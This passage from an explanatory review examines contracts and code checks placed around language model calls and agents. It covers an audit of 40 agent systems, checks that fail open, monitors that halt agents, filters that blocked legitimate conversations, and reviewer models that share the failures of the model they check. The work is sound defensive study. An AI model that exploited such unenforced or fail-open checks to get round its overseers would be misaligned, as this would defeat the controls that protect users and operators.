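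The more basic objection is that somebody has to write A and G first. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, call this the "specification bottleneck". Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, procedures, accident reports and people's unstated expectations. A phrase such as "maintain a safe distance" becomes precise only when somebody specifies the speed, weather and sensor uncertainty. A language model can draft the formula, but a valid formula may still omit an important exception. Zheng and colleagues consider a specification difficult even to state for many open-ended tasks. Bensalem and colleagues don't really dispute this, since they list turning informal intentions into checkable rules among their open problems.

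The objection is stronger than the case for layers, because a layer with no usable contract guarantees nothing. But it applies to some requirements more than others. Zheng and colleagues themselves favour contracts for the parts of a system whose correctness somebody can state and check, and the refund experiment shows that this can work well. The hospital could write a contract today for the units of a weight, the drugs its calculator covers and the tools its model may use, but not for "gives the nurse sound advice about warfarin".

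An informal contract needs no proof or probability. Zheng and colleagues treat contracts for learned components partly as documentation of when a component should work. A model card already provides this if the producer fills in the entries on intended and out-of-scope uses.

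## Checks that programs place around language model calls

A contract can also be a few lines of code in the program that uses a component. Programmers wrote such contracts long before language models existed, using a method called design by contract. They attach two statements to a piece of code: a pre-condition, which must be true before the code runs, and a post-condition, which will be true when it finishes. Java, for example, has a function that copies the part of a text between two positions. Its pre-condition is that the start position does not come after the end position. Its post-condition is that the result contains exactly the characters between them. In symbols, this is

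{P} C {Q}

which means that if P is true before the command C runs, Q is true afterwards. P and Q correspond to the assumptions and guarantees of a formal contract. A caller who satisfies P can use the result without checking it, because the code of C determines what it does.

A post-condition may cover only part of what the code should do. For example, "The result is no longer than the original text" is true of the copying function but would also be true of a function that copied the wrong words. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) points out that partial conditions are easier to write but detect fewer errors.

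### Contracts for machine learning libraries

People who train models usually rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code with contracts of the ordinary kind. For *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) read 1,565 posts about four popular libraries on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They extracted 413 contracts, most of them pre-conditions. One requires a programmer to call "fit", which trains a model, before "predict", which uses it. The most common kind, 28 percent, restricted the value of a single setting. Another 16 percent required one call to come at some point before another.

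About 57 percent of the violations crashed the program, which at least tells the programmer that something is wrong. Another 15 percent made it behave incorrectly without an error message. (These figures describe problems that people asked about, so they may not represent all violations.)

Library contracts cover the code that trains and runs a model, but not what the model has learned. The shopping site could satisfy every contract and still produce a classifier that labels the message about the missing cable as positive. The rule about "fit" and "predict", for example, doesn't specify what "predict" should return for a polite fault report.

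### Why the program has to check

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same notation to language models. Here C is a call in which the program sends a request to a model and receives a reply. The program's code does not fix the model's behaviour, which varies between runs and can change with its input text. Q is therefore guaranteed only where the program checks the reply before using it.

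They distinguish three strengths of constraint. Suppose the broadband company replaces its classifier with a language model that reads each message and moves it to the right desk. The model acts by outputting calls to tools, which are functions that the program runs. One requirement is that it never deletes a customer's message.

- **Requested in the prompt.** The company writes "Never delete a message" in the prompt. The model will probably obey, but the program does not verify this.
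- **Checked in code.** The program inspects each tool request and refuses any deletion. This fails only if the check has a bug, for example if it overlooks a tool that empties a whole folder.
- **Made impossible.** The company gives the model a single tool, which moves a message to one of three desks, and runs it from a mail account without permission to delete. No reply from the model can then delete anything.

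Making deletion impossible is the safest choice, but the company will need another way to remove spam. The model can still move a message to the wrong desk.

### 496 calls in 40 systems

Weng and colleagues studied 40 popular open-source agent systems, including programming agents, research assistants and programs that operate a web browser. They found 496 places in 13.4 million lines of code where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. The replies contained 917 outputs, of which 48 percent could affect what the program did next or run as code. In 73 percent of those cases, the output went only to the program or to another model, so nobody saw it before it took effect.

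To judge whether the programs checked these outputs properly, the researchers needed to know what each program should check. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and an analyst who reads the code first tends to inherit its omissions. They therefore divided the work among four language model agents, all built on GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. A specification agent read the code around the call and described the job, but not how the program did it. For the mail sorter, the description might begin, "Choose the desk that should answer a customer's message." Every statement had to remain true if somebody replaced the prompt, the reply format and the checks.
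2. A derivation agent saw only that description. It listed ways the job could go wrong and proposed constraints to prevent them. Each constraint had to prevent a failure that the agent could illustrate with an example, allow every legitimate reply, and add something that the other constraints did not cover.
3. An extraction agent saw only the code and listed the constraints that the program actually imposed.
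4. A comparison agent received the description and both lists, and judged whether the program met each expected constraint.

The process produced 5,017 implemented constraints and 2,699 expected ones.

The programs enforced 78 percent of the implemented constraints, either by checking them in code or by making a violation impossible. But of the constraints on the request itself, such as instructions and reply formats, the programs stated 67 percent to the model without enforcing them. Code could have checked 268 of these, which concerned form, though it can't check others, such as an instruction to reason carefully. For example, one trading system's prompt allows at most eight indicators, with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool request.

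Measured against the expected contracts, the programs did worse, leaving 63 percent of the constraints unmet:

| What the program did | Share of expected constraints |
|---|---|
| Enforced the constraint as required | 37% |
| Enforced it only for some values, conditions or paths through the code | 39% |
| Did not enforce it | 15% |
| Allowed what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| Enforced it too late or too weakly | 4% |

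Programs left 72 percent of expected post-conditions unmet, a higher share than for any other type of condition, although they nearly always used code for the post-conditions they did impose. They often checked that a reply had a readable form but not that it was acceptable. As a result, 82 percent of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3 percent met their whole expected contract.

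The 5.3 percent figure adds little to the 63 percent figure. The median job had four expected constraints, and if each had an independent 37 percent chance of being met, all four would be met less than 2 percent of the time. It is more worrying that the programs gave little extra protection to the calls that mattered most. Where outputs could steer the program, 61 percent of expected constraints were unmet, compared with 66 percent elsewhere.

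### Ten recurring gaps

Ten patterns account for 1,685 of the 1,697 unmet constraints. The examples in this table are invented for the mail sorter.

| Pattern | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked inputs | 330 | The program sends the model an empty message |
| Unchecked content | 253 | A summary mentions a refund the customer never requested |
| Partial format check | 249 | The program checks that the reply has a "desk" field, but not that it contains anything |
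| Underspecified prompt | 242 | The prompt does not define a complaint |
| Accepting failures | 146 | An unreadable reply sends the message to the general queue, as if the model had chosen it |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | The program accepts a desk that the company doesn't have |
| Check on some paths only | 101 | The program checks replies about emails, but not about web forms |
| Faulty request | 93 | The program cuts off a long message before the sentence that reports the fault |
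| Too much authority | 90 | The sorter can also delete messages |
| Check only in the prompt | 43 | The prompt names three desks, but the code accepts any reply |

Programmers call the fifth pattern failing open. One program in the study asks a model whether a topic is suitable and expects "Yes." or "No." It rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lower-case "no" counts as approval. Failing open can also disable later checks. In another program, two later checks would have blocked an action after an error, but an earlier step had already converted every error into an ordinary approval.

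*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives a rule that would prevent many such mistakes: a program should never treat missing evidence as a negative answer. If the broadband company's order database is offline, the sorter cannot check whether the customer has an order, so it should withhold a conclusion or pass the message to a person.

### Is an unmet constraint always a defect?

The 63 percent figure depends on expected contracts that a language model wrote. Three of the study's authors reviewed them, and two of the three judged every expected constraint without seeing the code. These two agreed closely by a measure suited to cases where most items are correct (0.95), but only moderately by Cohen's kappa (0.60). The reviewers were also correcting an existing list, which is easier than writing one and may have influenced their judgement. The study did not ask the programs' developers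 whether they accepted the constraints.

Weng and colleagues reply that the contracts can't simply reflect the code, since 15 percent of the expected constraints had no counterpart in it. This is good evidence that the two lists were independent, but it doesn't show that every expected constraint was necessary. The scoring is also strict, because a program that enforces a constraint on nearly every path still counts as failing to meet it. Counting only the constraints that programs ignored or contradicted would reduce the unmet share from 63 to 20 percent.

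The researchers examined by hand whether each gap could cause a security problem, through manipulated input or an ordinary model error. They ruled out 83 percent of the gaps. In 303 cases, another check stopped the bad value or limited it to a safe range. Another 84 gaps were in code that doesn't run under the default settings or at all. These gaps are weak grounds for calling a program defective, though a later change to the settings or the other check could expose them.

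However, the 83 percent is not the share of gaps that are harmless, because the screening also excluded gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a worse result. The largest excluded group, 716 gaps, arose before the model replied. If the sorter's prompt failed to define a complaint and the cable message sat in the general queue for two weeks, the screening would exclude that gap even though it mattered to the customer.

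In 114 of the remaining 290 gaps, the missing constraint itself contributed to the possible problem. Weng and colleagues traced these to 60 faults, triggered 38 of them in running software, and reported those 38 privately to the maintainers. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped the original failure in all 38 cases but completely fixed the fault in only 23.

The tests used one substitute model and up to ten attempts per fault, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. For 15 of the 22 faults that the tests could not trigger, the model refused to produce the harmful output or its provider's safety system blocked it. That protection is not part of the program, so it may disappear when the developer switches models.

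### Contracts for agents

Several proposals since 2025 offer developers a standard way to write such checks, though they use the word "contract" for different things. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) puts pre-conditions and post-conditions on the data that enter and leave each call. For Mao and colleagues, a contract lists what each agent in a team must receive and produce. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) separates hard rules, which an agent must never break, from soft ones, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. Song treats the contract as a versioned document that business staff approve and that tests refer to by rule number. Xiao and colleagues write rules about an agent's tool calls.

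*Agent Contracts* (2026) covers agents' budgets rather than their conduct. Each prompt includes the agent's remaining budget, and an outside monitor halts the agent when it exceeds a limit. Because the monitor checks after each action, a single large call can still exceed the limit.

| Proposal | What happens when a check fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leoveanu-Condrei | The model tries to correct its output; if it can't, the program may return the unverified output or a safe default | No experiment |
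| Mao and colleagues | The work does not move to the next stage | Tests on writing software and finding security flaws |
| Bhardwaj | The program prompts the model to recover from a soft violation | 1,980 sessions |
| Song | The agent withholds an answer, asks the user or hands over to a person | Two illustrative cases, neither a controlled experiment |
| Xiao and colleagues | The program blocks the call, substitutes a safer one or hands over to a person | Four benchmarks |

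Bhardwaj's results are weaker than one would expect from the number of sessions. In the main experiment, seven models each held 60 conversations as a financial adviser, half of them under a contract. The models obeyed 97.3 percent of hard rules with the contract and 96.1 percent without it, and the difference was statistically significant for only two models. The monitor recorded an average of 6.15 soft violations per conversation with the contract but only 0.10 without it. Bhardwaj attributes this gap to contracts making violations visible, but the 0.10 figure comes from running the same evaluator over the finished conversations without a contract, which should have made their violations visible too. Either the contract led to more soft violations or the two measurements were not equivalent.

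Contracts can also interfere with other safeguards. When Bhardwaj put the contract's rules in the prompt, words such as "prohibited" set off the cloud provider's content filter, which blocked 40 to 60 percent of legitimate conversations. The main experiments used a less strict filter.

Mao and colleagues found that their method also reduced failures by 8 to 47 percent when agents looked for security flaws in code. As in their programming tests, it is unknown how much the contracts alone contributed.

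The customer-service experiment by Xiao and colleagues is better evidence because it compared putting rules in the prompt with enforcing the same rules in code. The agent completed far more of the permitted tasks when code enforced the rules.

### Format and sound advice

A program can check whether a reply has the right format, whether a desk is on a list, whether a refund exceeds a limit and whether the refund was approved first. Rules that require something to happen eventually are harder to enforce. The monitor built by Xiao and colleagues can block an unapproved refund at once. But if every refund requires a later confirmation, the monitor can't establish a violation until the session ends, because the agent might still send the confirmation.

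Developers can sometimes replace a judgment about meaning with a check that code can perform. In the earlier example, the hospital's program accepted 93 as a weight in kilograms because the field contained a number. The hospital could instead require the model to copy the figure and the unit from the nurse's question. The program would confirm that "93 lb" appears in the question and do the conversion itself. A model update that stopped converting pounds would then do no harm. But if the question mentioned two patients, the model could still copy the wrong patient's weight and pass the check.

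No similar check can establish that advice about warfarin is sound. A program can confirm that the answer mentions the drug and cites an approved document, but the advice may still be wrong. Weng and colleagues met the same limit when repairing faults. Some of their repairs remained incomplete because the program would have had to judge what a text meant.

Song's method keeps code checks separate from ratings by a language model and requires an agent to pass both. It sensibly counts a failure when the rating model can't reach a verdict on a safety rule. But a second model is a poor safeguard if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested how often that happens. Its main experiment covered 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks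 where at least one failed.

Suppose the hospital's model and its reviewer each fail on 10 percent of questions. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same question 1 percent of the time. With the overlap found in that experiment, this would rise to about 9.5 percent, so the reviewer would catch very few of the model's failures. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not significantly reduce it further. The hospital should therefore at least use a different model as the reviewer, and have a pharmacist check a sample of the answers the reviewer approves.
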